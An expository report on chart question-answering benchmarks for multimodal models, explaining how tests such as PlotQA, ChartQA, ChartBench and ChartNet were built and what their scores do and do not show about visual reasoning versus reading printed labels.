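# Chart understanding in multimodal models: what synthetic and expert-written benchmarks can show about visual reasoning

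## What a chart test consists of, and what "synthetic" means

Chart question answering tests multimodal models, which are AI models that take images as well as text and answer in text. The model gets an image of a chart and a question about it, and a grader compares its answer with a stored correct one. Researchers have built large tests of this kind since 2017. Kafle, Price and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons for building *DVQA*, a test on bar charts. First, a program that could read charts could extract the data they contain in scientific papers, web pages and business reports. Second, chart questions could test broader abilities, since answering one can take attention, memory, measurement and several steps of reasoning.

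Someone who only wants to get numbers out of reports can judge a model by whether its answers are right. But treating the score as a sign of reasoning also requires knowing how the model reached those answers, which a score alone rarely shows.

### How a chart encodes numbers

A chart turns a table of numbers into shapes. Munzner's *Visualization Analysis & Design* calls these shapes "marks" (points, lines, areas) and the properties that vary with the data "channels" (position, length, angle, colour and so on). In a bar chart, the marks are the bars, and the height of each bar's top represents the number. Other parts of the chart let a reader turn the shape back into a value. An axis supplies a scale, usually with gridlines at round numbers. A legend matches colours or patterns with names. Some charts also print the value next to each mark as a data label, which a reader can use instead of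 the axis.

In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) ranked visual channels by how accurately people read them, from best to worst: position along a common scale; position on scales that do not line up; length, direction and angle; area; and shading and colour saturation. On their account, people reading a bar chart mostly judge position, while people reading a pie chart mostly judge angle. The ranking describes human perception, and a model's errors may not follow the same order.

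The two statisticians also warned against treating accuracy as the whole point. They agreed that a table would be better if the only goal were to convey numbers to many decimal places. But people draw charts to show patterns that are hard to find in a column of figures. A test that asks only about single values therefore examines chart reading on a task better suited to a table.

### What one test item contains

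*From Pixels to Insights* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as predicting a text response **y** from a chart image **c** and a text query **q**. To score the response, a test also needs an answer key and a grading rule for deciding whether the response agrees with the key. The key is the stored correct answer, sometimes with a range of values that also count.

In a sample item from Chartography, a test from the data-labelling company Surge AI, the image is a pediatric growth chart and the question is what height corresponds to the 50th percentile for a four-year-old girl, to the nearest half centimetre. The answer key is 100.5 cm, and anything from 100 to 101 cm passes.

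The form of the answer matters too. *FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) used only yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer. Its strongest baseline model scored 72.40% on charts with unfamiliar colour combinations, which is much less impressive given that random guessing would score about 50%.

### Three questions about four bars

An invented bar chart shows the number of loans that four library branches made in a year: Ashby 24,000, Brook 41,000, Cray 38,000 and Dene 63,000. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 80,000, with a numbered gridline every 20,000. The chart has two versions, which are identical except that only one has a data label above each bar.

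*What is the highest number on the vertical axis?* The answer is 80,000 in both versions. A model has to recognise printed text and tell the axis from the rest of the picture. Deleting the bars would not change the answer.

*How many loans did Brook make?* On the labelled chart the model finds the name, finds the number above that bar and repeats it. This is extraction, and the height of the bar plays no part: draw Brook's bar at half its height, leave the label alone, and the procedure still returns 41,000. On the unlabelled chart the height is all there is to go on. Suppose the plot area is 400 pixels tall, so that gridlines sit 100 pixels apart and the top of Brook's bar lies 5 pixels above the 40,000 line. Then

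value = 40,000 + (5 / 100) × 20,000 = 41,000.

In visual estimation, a reader measures a value roughly by finding the nearest gridlines and judging the fraction between them. A grouped bar chart takes more work. As Kafle and colleagues describe it, the reader must match a colour and hatching to the legend, find the right group of bars, measure one bar against the axis and, if necessary, interpolate. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

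The grading rule determines how much of this work a model must do to pass. Many chart tests accept any number within 5% of the answer key, which here means 38,950 to 43,050. A model that reports the nearest gridline, 40,000, passes under that rule without interpolating, but would fail if the test required an exact match.

*Which branch came closest to Brook?* Cray did. On the labelled chart, a reader can find this by subtraction, since the gaps are 17,000, 3,000 and 22,000. This is reasoning of a kind, but someone who heard the four names and numbers over the telephone could do it equally well. On the unlabelled chart, a viewer can see that two of the bars end at nearly the same height. Reaching the answer through a relation in the image is visual reasoning. But a model could also estimate every bar and subtract, and the estimates could be very crude, since even values rounded to the nearest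 10,000 give Cray. A small change in the question's wording can change which methods work. If it asks which of Brook and Cray lent more, the same rounding gives a tie, but the 15-pixel step between the bars is still easy to see.

Teachers were classifying questions in similar ways long before anyone tested models. *Interpretation of Graphs* (Monteiro and Ainley, 2003) describes the three levels that the education researcher Frances Curcio used for questions about graphs, with examples about raisins in boxes. "Reading the data" is finding the fewest raisins in any box. "Reading between the data" is working out whether all the boxes hold the same number. "Reading beyond the data" is predicting the count in an unopened box, and none of the library questions asks for this kind of prediction. Monteiro and Ainley interviewed student teachers and found their responses hard to fit into such hierarchies.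 One student, asked to predict a rate of road casualties, combined the line on the graph with news coverage and a gut feeling. The levels work well enough for sorting questions but are a poor guide to how a person reached an answer.

For models, *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the distinctions drawn here. It classes copying a printed "37%" from a pie slice as textual reasoning, because the insight is already there in text. Using the axis to judge that an unlabelled bar stands at about 37 counts as visual extraction, which the paper treats as a subclass of visual reasoning.

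Other papers use the same words differently, so category scores are risky to compare. *Chart Question Answering* (Hoque, Kavehzadeh and Masry, 2022) defines a question as visual if its wording refers to a colour, height or length. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" If that bar has a data label, the model only has to find the bar and copy the label. "Reasoning" is used just as loosely. One reasoning question in *PlotQA* (Methani, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) asks for the ratio of Lebanon's 2010 diesel price to its 2014 price. Once the model has the two prices, it only has to divide one by the other.

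### From a score to a claim

A score of 87% on a chart test means only that 87% of a model's answers to those questions, about those images, counted as correct under one grading rule. Several other things must be true before the score supports the much broader claim that models reason over visualised data.

A test result has to carry over to other questions about the same charts and to other charts. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), who built the CharXiv test from figures in research papers, checked this using 174 items from older tests. When they kept the charts but wrote new questions, the open model SPHINX V2's score fell from 63.2% to below 29%. The proprietary models' scores barely changed, so a test that is a fair guide to one model's ability can be badly misleading about another's.

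The result also has to hold across different image resolutions and thinking times, and whether or not the model can crop the picture or run code on it. A model that measures pixels with a program may get the same score as one that answers from a single look, but for different reasons.

Finally, a score supports a claim about an ability only if the model used that ability to answer. Tang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down all the explicit text in each ChartQA chart, without seeing the question or estimating any unprinted value. Answering from those notes alone, the model scored 74.1%, against 87.4% with the images. Reading print was enough for most of the score, so the score cannot be strong evidence of visual reasoning, although the experiment does not prove that the model relied on text when it had the image. On the researchers' own test, the model scored only 15.2%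 from notes, against 61.3% with the images.

This last requirement is separate from the others, and good generalisation does not show that it has been met. A model that only read data labels might read them perfectly on every published chart that has them, so its score would generalise to new labelled charts, but the claim that it reasons visually would still be false.

If a model gives the right answer about a labelled chart, it makes no practical difference to the user whether the model read the printed text or reasoned from the visual marks. The difference matters when the labels are missing, as they often are. According to *ChartAgent* (2025), more than 75% of the images in ChartBench, a widely used test, have no printed values. A test can make it harder to answer mainly from text, but preventing it is difficult. Tang and colleagues set out to test visual reasoning, yet they class 234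 of their 1,000 test questions as answerable by either mainly textual or mainly visual means.

### Three meanings of "synthetic"

Papers in this field often call a rival test synthetic, usually as a criticism, but they mean different things by it. Methani and colleagues apply the word to FigureQA and DVQA and contrast it with data from real sources, so they mean the *numbers*. Masry and colleagues call a group of tests "mostly synthetic" even though one of them, LEAF-QA, plots real data; their first complaint is that the *questions* came from templates. Wang and colleagues classify PlotQA as synthetic because plotting software made its *images*.

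These properties vary independently. *The State of the Art in Creating Visualization Corpora* (Chen and Liu, 2023) surveys 56 chart collections and records how researchers obtained the charts separately from how they produced the annotations. Descriptions of chart tests need to make the same distinction and also record where the numbers came from.

| Test | Numbers | Chart images | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
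| FigureQA | Invented | Software-drawn for the test | Templates, yes or no |
| DVQA | Invented | Software-drawn for the test | Templates |
| PlotQA | Real, from the World Bank and other public sources | Software-drawn for the test | Templates distilled from crowd workers' questions |
| ChartQA | Real | Published, from four websites | 9,608 human-written, 23,111 machine-generated |
| CharXiv | Real, from research papers | Published | Templates for basic questions; graduate students for reasoning questions, some adapted from model-written samples |
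| Chartography | From charts in professional use | Made for professional work | Written by practitioners |

Calling both PlotQA and ChartQA "synthetic" is inaccurate. PlotQA uses real statistics, but software drew its charts to fill the dataset. ChartQA uses charts that organisations published for readers. People wrote some of its questions, but a language model generated most of them from human-written summaries, and ChartQA is synthetic only in that sense. Wang and colleagues fairly complain that charts from four websites look too much alike. But they also use the term "artificial charts" for the results of every approach they criticise, including ChartQA's, which confuses a lack of variety with a lack of authenticity.

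Nor does "synthetic" mean easy, or limited to extraction. FigureQA is synthetic in all three senses, and its questions concern relations between marks: whether two lines intersect, which has the greatest area beneath it, which is the roughest. Kahou and colleagues defined roughness as the total change in slope along a line of *n* points:

Roughness = Σ | (yᵢ₊₂ − yᵢ₊₁)/(xᵢ₊₂ − xᵢ₊₁) − (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) |, summed from i = 1 to n − 2.

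The chart has no label giving that quantity. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could compute the right answer exactly. They gave reliable answers and control over difficulty as reasons for working this way. By contrast, a human-written ChartQA question about a published chart asks for the percentage of men who think Valentine's Day is overrated. Masry and colleagues classify it as data retrieval, and if the chart prints the figure, a model can answer by copying it.

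A score on templated questions may not extend to questions that people would phrase for themselves, and a score on software-drawn charts may not extend to charts in other styles. Invented numbers have one advantage, which is that a model cannot recall a random value from general knowledge, though it may still have trained on the dataset itself. PlotQA lacks this advantage because it plots real indicators, such as national fertility rates, which a model may have seen in its training text.

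## How the charts and questions of PlotQA and ChartQA were made

The first large chart tests were generated entirely by software. For FigureQA, Kahou and colleagues generated random numbers that followed common shapes, such as straight lines and bell curves, and plotted them. They named every bar, line and slice after its colour and produced all the questions from 15 templates. A typical question is "Is Deep Pink the minimum?" They avoided real subjects because they wanted to study reasoning about figures without also testing common sense or the ability to read small print. Kafle and colleagues built DVQA in much the same way, but drew only bar charts and labelled them with common English nouns. One chart gives the accuracy of algorithms with names like "vice" on datasets with names like "fear".

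Methani and colleagues thought FigureQA and DVQA were too far from what people do with charts. No question in FigureQA has a number as its answer. In DVQA the values are whole numbers from a fixed range, so a model can answer by choosing the right axis label. For PlotQA, released in 2019, they still drew the charts with software, but they plotted real statistics and based the question templates on questions that people had asked.

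### From public tables to 28.9 million questions

To build PlotQA, Methani and colleagues first crawled World Bank Open Data, the Global Terrorism Database and similar public sources. They extracted 841 variables, such as rainfall and coal production, for 160 entities, including countries, cities, films and foods. The data cover 1960 to 2016, with values from zero to 3.5 quadrillion.

A program then turned combinations of variables and entities into 224,377 bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. For each chart, it randomly chose the font size, line and marker styles, legend position and colours (from a set of 73), as well as whether to draw gridlines and whether to write the axis numbers in scientific notation. Each chart had 2 to 12 positions along the horizontal axis and up to four legend entries.

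Because paying people to write questions for every chart would have cost too much, the researchers showed only 1,400 of the charts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Five workers wrote questions about each chart, for ten cents per question. They were told to ask complex questions that involved several parts of the chart. The researchers sorted the 7,000 questions by hand into 74 templates: 18 about the chart's structure (how many groups of bars are there?), 19 about retrieving a piece of data, and 37 that they classed as reasoning.

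One of the reasoning templates asks for the difference between the highest and the lowest *Y label* of a *legend label*. A chart in the dataset shows how many hours it takes to prepare and pay taxes in Kuwait, Liberia, Malaysia and Peru from 2007 to 2012. To make a question, the program puts the name of that variable into the first slot and "Peru" into the second. To make the answer, it goes to the table behind the chart, finds Peru's six values (424, 424, 380, 380, 309 and 293) and subtracts:

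424 − 293 = 131.

Replacing Peru with Malaysia gives another question, with the answer 166 − 133 = 33. Repeating this across all the charts and templates produced 28,952,641 questions, or about 129 per chart.

Filling template slots mechanically produces bad English. For example, the variable "Race of students" became "the race of the students(%) of Asian". In-house annotators rewrote this as "the percentage of Asian students" and paraphrased the other variables and templates where needed, so the automated process also involved a good deal of manual work.

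The procedure also changed the mix of questions. Reasoning templates make up half of the 74 templates but produced about 82% of the finished questions, presumably because a template with slots for two countries and two years can be filled in far more ways than one for the chart's title. PlotQA's proportions are therefore weak evidence of how often the workers, or anyone else, would ask each kind of question.

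### What models and people scored on PlotQA at release

Among existing systems for answering questions about images, SAN did best on PlotQA, but it scored only 7.76%, not far above the 5.35% of a baseline given only the questions. These systems had little chance of doing better because they either chose an answer from a fixed list or copied text from the image, and about 81% of PlotQA's questions have answers that are in neither place.

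Methani and colleagues built a system of their own that scored 22.52%. A classifier looks at the question and sends it down one of two routes. If a short list of common answers is likely to contain the right one, a SAN-style model picks from the list. Otherwise the question goes through a four-stage pipeline, which

1. finds the bars, lines, legend entries and pieces of text and draws a box around each;
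2. reads the text inside the boxes;
3. matches bars to legend entries by colour, estimates each bar's value by interpolating between the nearest axis labels, and assembles a table;
4. answers the question from the table.

The pipeline read 93% of the text correctly but had trouble measuring bars. In one example, the box it drew around a bar overlapped the true box enough to count as correct by the usual standard for photographs, but was tall enough to turn a value of 680 into 760. The extracted tables scored only 0.68 out of 1 against the originals on a measure that counts both missing and wrong entries. On questions with open-ended answers, the system got 57.39% right when it had to retrieve one value and 14.95% when it had to combine several. Wrong bar heights lead to wrong calculations, although small errors sometimes fall within PlotQA's 5% tolerance. For the Peru question, the pipeline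 read 420 and 295 and answered 125, which was just close enough to pass.

In-house annotators did much better, correctly answering 80.47% of 5,860 questions about 160 charts. Most of their mistakes came from not reading values precisely enough, even though answers within 5% were accepted. Their accuracy was 58.01% on reasoning questions with open-ended answers.

This is a weakness of computing the answer key from the table, because the key is exact but the picture may not contain enough information for a viewer to reach it. FigureQA has a milder form of the same problem. Kahou and colleagues had their editorial staff answer 16,876 questions, and the staff scored 91.21% overall, against 72.18% for the best model on the same questions. The staff were right about 97% of the time when asked for a minimum or maximum, but only 78% to 80% when asked which line was smoothest or roughest. Some lines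 differed in roughness by too little for anyone to see, so a model that fails such a question does not necessarily reason worse than a person.

### What software-drawn charts do well

Still, exact answers are useful, and a program that has the chart's data can generate millions of them. It also records the position of each bar and label, so Methani and colleagues could train the first stage of their pipeline without hiring people to draw bounding boxes.

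Control over the charts is just as useful, and harder to get any other way. Kahou and colleagues split their 100 colours into two sets. Each chart type took its colours from one set in training and from the other in one of the test sets. The same model scored 76.52% on charts with the familiar pairing and 72.40% on charts with the swapped one. Nothing else about the charts had changed, so the unfamiliar colouring caused the four-point drop. Balancing the "yes" and "no" answers also worked, since a model that saw only the questions scored 50.01%, about the same as guessing.

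Kafle and colleagues did something similar with words in DVQA, which has one test set whose labels also occur in training and another that uses 500 new nouns. Masry and colleagues, who made ChartQA, later ran several systems on both sets. T5, a language model that answered from a table extracted from the chart, scored 89.01% with familiar words and 76.89% with new ones. VisionTaPas, a system they designed to use the extracted table and the image together, scored about 94.5% on both. So the new vocabulary was a problem for T5 but not for VisionTaPas. This would be very hard to learn from published charts, where new words tend to come with a new subject, publisher and layout.

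### What they leave out

The drawback is that the charts vary only in the ways they were programmed to. PlotQA's generator picks a legend position and a colour without regard to what the chart is about or what a reader should notice. Human designers break such patterns when it suits them. Masry and colleagues found this when extracting data from charts by the Pew Research Center, a polling and social research organisation. Some charts had no coloured keys in the legend, or gave every key the same colour. In one of them, only vertical alignment showed that the numbers 17 and 29 belonged under the heading "More". PlotQA's pipeline matches bars to legend entries by colour, so it would have had no way to match them in these charts.

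PlotQA's charts also lack clutter. Each can hold at most twelve positions and four series. Methani and colleagues list ten kinds of element that carry data in the charts, all of them titles, axis labels, legend parts, bars or lines. The charts have no arrows pointing to a recession and no notes explaining a break in the series.

The list also omits data labels, and this omission makes PlotQA harder because a model has to estimate the values. More realistic charts can be less visually difficult. When a publisher prints the value above every bar, the chart is more helpful to readers but is a weaker test of whether a model can measure a bar.

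Rare chart types hardly appear. Together, FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA cover only bar, line, dot and pie charts. A 2022 survey by Hoque and colleagues found that none of the dedicated chart question answering systems it reviewed could handle maps, although maps are common, and that all of them worked on a single chart at a time. The complaint about appearance has also persisted since the early datasets. *CharTool* (2026), which describes a system for training models to use tools on charts, combines code-drawn charts with figures from scientific papers because the code-drawn ones often fall short in visual quality and diversity.

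Masry and colleagues reported that PlotQA's data extraction was specific to its own charts and did not generalise well to published ones, but they gave no figure for this. To be able to test the PlotQA system on ChartQA, they replaced its extraction stage with their own. The modified system scored 38.00%.

The original extractor had adapted to the patterns of one chart generator, but that does not mean PlotQA's charts were easy to read. The replacement extractor recovered data with similar accuracy from the two collections, between about 81% and 84%, and had difficulty with PlotQA's many very large values.

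### How ChartQA collected its charts and questions

Masry and colleagues instead built ChartQA from published charts, which they crawled from four websites: Statista, which presents statistics on business, politics and many other topics; the Pew Research Center; Our World in Data, which covers global issues such as health and economic growth; and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes data for policymakers. They could also collect the tables behind the charts from every site except Pew, which offered only images. The dataset has 20,882 bar, line and pie charts, and its questions come in two parts made by very different methods.

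Mechanical Turk workers wrote 9,608 questions about 4,804 of the charts, two for each. The researchers asked for "compositional" questions, which take at least two mathematical or logical operations, and "visual" questions, which mention a colour, length or other property of a mark. A second worker then answered each question. The two workers' answers matched exactly 61.04% of the time, or 78.55% in a sample checked by hand, ignoring typos and differences of wording. The researchers settled the mismatches themselves.

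In a sample of 300 of these questions, 43.0% were compositional, 10.7% were visual, 33.3% were both and 13.0% were data retrieval. Masry and colleagues had told the workers to write compositional questions, so the sample mostly shows that the workers followed instructions, though the researchers took the large share of such questions to reflect how people use charts. PlotQA's crowd workers were given similar instructions, so neither dataset is evidence of what people ask about charts without being told what kinds of questions to write.

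The researchers used two copies of the language model T5 to generate the other 23,111 questions from the short, human-written summaries that come with Statista charts. One copy selected a phrase from the summary as a possible answer, and the other generated a question to fit it. For example, from a summary that listed heart disease as the second leading cause of death among American state prisoners in 2018, the models produced a question asking for the second leading cause, with "heart disease" as the answer.

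Some of the questions produced could not be answered from the chart, such as one about which province includes Cape Town. The researchers therefore removed any question whose answer did not appear in the chart's data table. They then checked 1,250 questions by hand, found that 86.64% were complete, answerable and correct, and cleaned the test portion further.

Because the filter requires answers to be in the table already, machine-generated questions can't ask for a sum, a difference or an average unless the result happens to match an entry. A model may still have to compare values to find the answer, as with the second leading cause of death, but if the chart has data labels, a numerical answer is probably printed on the chart.

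Masry and colleagues do not report how many of the ChartQA charts have data labels, but they say they made sure the labels were visible while workers wrote and answered questions, so that the workers could do the arithmetic accurately. This suggests that answering a ChartQA question, even a hard one, normally started with reading printed numbers. That fits the later finding by Tang and colleagues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer nearly three-quarters of the test from a transcript of the printed text.

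### Real charts from a narrow range

Organisations that publish thousands of charts usually have a house style, so a collection built from a few of them reflects their habits. About 89% of the charts in ChartQA come from Statista, including every chart in the part with machine-generated questions and just over half of those in the part with human-written questions. Bar charts make up about 89% of the machine-generated part and 65% of the human-written part. Nearly half of the charts from Pew, another source, are about American politics and policy.

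If a publisher uses the same template for every chart, its charts may vary no more than those from a research generator. But people encounter the publisher's charts in practice, so a high score on them has some direct practical value. ChartQA can show a lot about how a model will handle Statista's bar charts. Its authentic images don't make it a better guide to how the model will handle a hospital's dosing chart or a geologist's cross-section, because those are different kinds of images.

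### What transferred between the two tests

VisionTaPas was the best of the models that Masry and colleagues trained on ChartQA alone. With the data table extracted from the image, it scored 29.60% on the 1,250 human-written test questions and 61.44% on the 1,250 machine-generated ones, for an overall score of 45.52%. In a sample of 200 human-written questions, it got 60% of the data-retrieval questions right and about 16% of the purely visual ones.

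The researchers also trained VisionTaPas and VL-T5, a version of T5 that takes image features as well as text, on PlotQA, either instead of ChartQA's training questions or before them. The table gives accuracy on ChartQA's test questions, in per cent.

| Model | Training data | Human-written | Machine-generated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | ChartQA | 29.60 | 61.44 | 45.52 |
| VisionTaPas | PlotQA only | 25.12 | 38.80 | 31.96 |
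| VisionTaPas | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 32.56 | 61.60 | 47.08 |
| VL-T5 | ChartQA | 26.24 | 56.88 | 41.56 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA only | 22.08 | 19.84 | 20.96 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 40.08 | 63.60 | 51.84 |

PlotQA was a poor substitute for ChartQA's own training data. Masry and colleagues attributed the drop in scores to ChartQA's harder visual and compositional questions and its more varied wording. The results on the two halves of the test suggest that wording mattered more. The hard visual and compositional questions are concentrated in the human-written half, yet both models lost only about four points there. Nearly all of the drop was on the machine-generated questions, where VisionTaPas lost 23 points and VL-T5 lost 37. Those questions are mostly simpler, but they use about twice as many different words as the human-written ones, and a model trained on only 74 templates may not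 recognise an easy question in a new phrasing. However, scores on the human-written half were lower to begin with, so they had less room to fall.

Training on PlotQA first raised VL-T5's score by ten points overall and by nearly fourteen on the human-written questions. It improved mainly on compositional questions that do not nest one operation inside another, as subtracting a value from a sum does. VisionTaPas gained less than two points, which the researchers attribute to its inability to do nested arithmetic at all. Training on millions of artificial questions could evidently teach a model some arithmetic that carried over to published charts, as long as the model then saw some published charts and ordinary phrasing too.

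### ChartQA scores since 2022

In the original paper, the best result for a system that had to get its data from the image was 51.84%. When the researchers supplied the true data table, VisionTaPas reached 61.84%. In 2025, Tang and colleagues measured 87.4% without the table for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading proprietary model. Open-weight models were level with it a year later, also without the table. Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, reports 87.3% for InternVL3.5 and 85.3% for Qwen3-VL.

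The models have improved since 2022, and they also work differently. The 2022 models were trained on ChartQA's training questions and relied on a separate program to extract a table from the chart. Recent models are general-purpose systems that take the image directly. They may also have been trained on ChartQA, since its training questions are public.

*ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes performance on ChartQA as saturated and blames the benchmark's bias towards basic data extraction. That seems right for the overall score, but this score averages two halves that differ in difficulty, one machine-generated and one human-written. A model that got every machine-generated question right and a quarter of the human-written ones wrong would score 87.5%. When a paper reports only the overall score, readers can't tell whether the remaining errors are scattered or almost entirely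 among the questions that need reasoning.

Not all of the scores are high, either. Kim measured only 69.2% for Gemma 4, a 2026 model that does about as well as the other two on most of the image tests in the same paper. This gap could come from a real weakness with charts or from the way the model formats its answers, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Kim's 2026 paper uses ChartQA, along with ten other tests, to check how much harm is done by deleting parts of a model, not to find out which model reads charts best. The three models are mixtures of experts, which means that they contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. All of the experts take up memory, so deleting the ones that matter least would save money, and Kim proposes a way to choose them. InternVL3.5 still scored 87.0% on ChartQA with a quarter of its experts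 gone, but its score fell to 76.7% with half of them gone.

A saturated test can no longer rank the strongest models, but it still works well for detecting damage. A ten-point drop is a clear sign that something has broken in whatever the model was doing before, whether that was visual reasoning or reading numbers off labels.

### Charts drawn by models that write code

PlotQA's charts could vary only in ways chosen in advance. Language models that write plotting code have loosened that restriction. ChartX, a test from 2024, has about 6,000 charts of 18 types, each with its code, data table, description and questions. Kondic and colleagues built ChartNet, a training set of 1.5 million charts of 24 types, drawn with six plotting libraries. In *MIT researchers teach AI models to interpret charts* (Zewe, 2026), Kondic says the set is so large because a model may need to see thousands of examples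 before it can reliably recognise a line chart.

ChartNet begins with 150,000 existing chart images. A multimodal model writes Python code that roughly reproduces each one. A language model then repeatedly rewrites the code, changing the chart type, numbers, topic and styling, so that one original can produce hundreds of variants. About 77% of the resulting programs run. Another model rejects 36.5% of the images for overlapping text, cropped labels or similar defects.

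Kondic and colleagues checked this last step by having people examine 3,157 charts. Before filtering, 14.9% had faults that made them harder to read, and after filtering 5.9% did. Together with the rejection rate, these figures imply that the filter caught about three-quarters of the bad charts, and that roughly two-thirds of the charts it rejected were fine. Losing good charts matters little in a set this large. The remaining 5.9% matters more, since it would amount to tens of thousands of flawed charts in the full set.

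This method produces more varied and complex questions than templates can, but it loses some of the exactness of the answers, which used to be the best argument for software-drawn charts. PlotQA's program computed each answer from the table. In ChartNet, a multimodal model writes a complicated question about the chart and describes what the chart shows, and then a language model that is not given the image works out the answer from the description. The stored answer can therefore be wrong if either model makes a mistake. A smaller part of the dataset, which asks where things are in the image, still gets its answers from the plotting code. Human annotators also verified the descriptions and tables of 96,643 charts.

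Kondic and colleagues set aside 2,000 of ChartNet's synthetic charts as a test and trained five small models on the rest. All five improved on every task. A two-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Vision went from 53.8% to 70.3% at recovering the data table and from 59.9% to 65.0% at answering questions. Several of the trained models beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was well behind the best models by the time of the comparison. However, the test charts were made by the same process as the training data, and an answer to a question counts as correct if it is close to the one a model wrote when the dataset was made.

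The more informative trials used charts from other benchmarks. On ChartMimic, which tests whether a model can write code to reproduce a chart, Granite Vision's score rose from 30.8 to 58.4 after training on the synthetic charts. On ChartCap, which tests chart summaries, its score rose from 1.6 to 12.4 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. The ChartMimic score of a larger model, LLaVA, also nearly doubled, but its BLEU score on ChartCap rose by only 0.7. The improvement in code is impressive and fairly hard to explain away, because a program that reproduces a chart has to get a lot about the chart right. BLEU is weaker evidence, since a model can raise its score by learning how such summaries are usually phrased.

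Neither of these tests asks questions about published charts, so they do not show that ChartNet would improve a model's answers to such questions. The pruning experiments provide more relevant evidence. To decide which experts to delete, Kim ran 1,000 sample inputs through each model and measured how much each expert contributed. When the samples were mainly conversations about ordinary photographs, deleting half of Qwen3-VL's experts lowered its ChartQA score from 85.3% to 69.6%. When Kim replaced 300 of the samples with charts and reasoning text from ChartNet and repeated the selection, the pruned model scored 83.5%.

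That experiment involved no training. The synthetic samples only helped to identify which parts of the network to keep, and those parts included ones that Qwen3-VL needs for ChartQA's published charts. The model must therefore use many of the same parts for both kinds of chart. The experiment doesn't show whether those parts measure bars or read labels. Some of the experts kept because of the ChartNet samples may also have had more to do with text than with charts, since the samples included long passages of written reasoning as well as images.

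## Questions that can be answered from printed text, a table or memory

A model can get a chart question right while doing very little with the shapes in the chart. It may copy a data label, convert the chart to a table and calculate from that, or reproduce a fact from its training data. Researchers have investigated these possibilities by removing the labels, replacing the image with a table, or withholding the chart altogether.

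### Printed numbers

*ChartBench* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested how much data labels help by using software-drawn charts of 42 types, with and without labels. It compared only charts that had both versions, so each pair showed the same data.

Four of their five kinds of question ask the model to judge whether a statement is true. The statement may be about the type of chart, a single value, a comparison between values, or a feature of the whole chart such as its maximum. Each statement has a true and a false version that differ only in the value they give, and the false value comes from elsewhere in the chart's data. The model sees the two versions separately and scores only if it judges both correctly. A model that always says yes therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average. The fifth kind of question asks for a number and allows an error of up to 5%.

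The table gives the results, in per cent, for GPT-4o and for GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 model with image input.

| Question | GPT-4o, labels | GPT-4o, no labels | GPT-4V, labels | GPT-4V, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart type | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Judging one value | 87.5 | 37.5 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| Comparing values | 72.5 | 80.0 | 67.5 | 57.5 |
| Whole chart | 87.5 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 37.5 |
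| Giving a number | 74.0 | 32.5 | 82.0 | 15.0 |
| Average | 83.3 | 61.0 | 77.4 | 43.0 |

GPT-4V could usually give the requested number when a chart had labels. Without labels, it was wrong 85% of the time, even though the grading rule allowed small measurement errors. It scored 7.5% on judging single values, worse than random guessing, because it often gave the same verdict on both versions of a statement.

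GPT-4o's accuracy on comparison questions did not fall when the labels were removed. The rise from 72.5% to 80.0% is probably noise, because scores on the true-or-false questions move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions of each kind and a difference of only three correct answers. But if the model had been comparing values by reading the labels, removing them should have lowered its score. It may have seen which bar was taller, or made rough estimates and compared those, which is often enough.

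Labels helped the stronger models most. MiniGPT-v2, a weak open model, averaged about the same with labels (21.5%) as without (20.5%), presumably because it could make little use of the printed numbers. GPT-4V led it by 56 points on labelled charts but only 23 on unlabelled ones. A test with only labelled charts would have greatly exaggerated GPT-4V's advantage in reading the marks themselves.

Training on unlabelled charts did not close the gap between scores on labelled and unlabelled charts. Xu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on their own charts, about 85% of which have no labels. Its score on unlabelled charts rose from 28.7% to 43.7%, but its score on labelled ones rose nearly as much, from 45.7% to 60.0%.

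These experiments show that the models needed labels to get exact values, but not that they ignore the bars when labels are present, since a model still has to match each label to its bar. In their transcript experiment, Tang and colleagues removed the picture instead, and the printed text was still enough to answer most ChartQA questions.

### Working from a table

A chart without labels can also become text if a program measures the marks and writes down the results. *DePlot* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) divides chart question answering between two models. The first, also called DePlot, is a small model that takes the image and writes out the underlying table as lines of text, with vertical bars between the cells. The researchers trained it on about half a million charts paired with their tables, drawn from PlotQA, ChartQA and a synthetic set of their own. A large language model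 then receives the table, the question and one worked example, but not the image.

One question asks for the difference between two quantities: the combined shares of Indonesia and Ireland, and the share of Mauritania. DePlot's table contains 2.88, 2.33 and 4.15, so the language model only has to calculate

(2.88 + 2.33) − 4.15 = 1.06.

MatCha, an earlier system that answered directly from the image, gave 0.07.

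The best version of the pipeline used two language models. Google's FlanPaLM reasoned in words, and OpenAI's Codex wrote short programs. Each produced ten answers, and the most common of the twenty became the final answer. This scored 79.3% on ChartQA, with 91.0% on the machine-generated questions and 67.6% on the human-written ones. MatCha, which had trained on thousands of ChartQA questions, did about as well on the machine-generated questions (90.2%) but got only 38.2% on the human-written ones. Better arithmetic made a big difference on these harder questions without requiring better visual perception.

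If a language model can answer a question from the table, a right answer cannot show that a model reasoned over the chart's visual form. In these results, that applies to about two-thirds of ChartQA's human-written test questions and nine-tenths of its machine-generated ones. The true proportions may well be higher, since some failures will have come from errors in the table or the arithmetic.

But a program still has to produce the table, and if the chart has no labels, it must estimate every value from the picture. DePlot does this for PlotQA's charts, so the pipeline as a whole does use visual information. Once it has the values, it no longer uses the shapes. This report calls that process visual estimation followed by reasoning in text.

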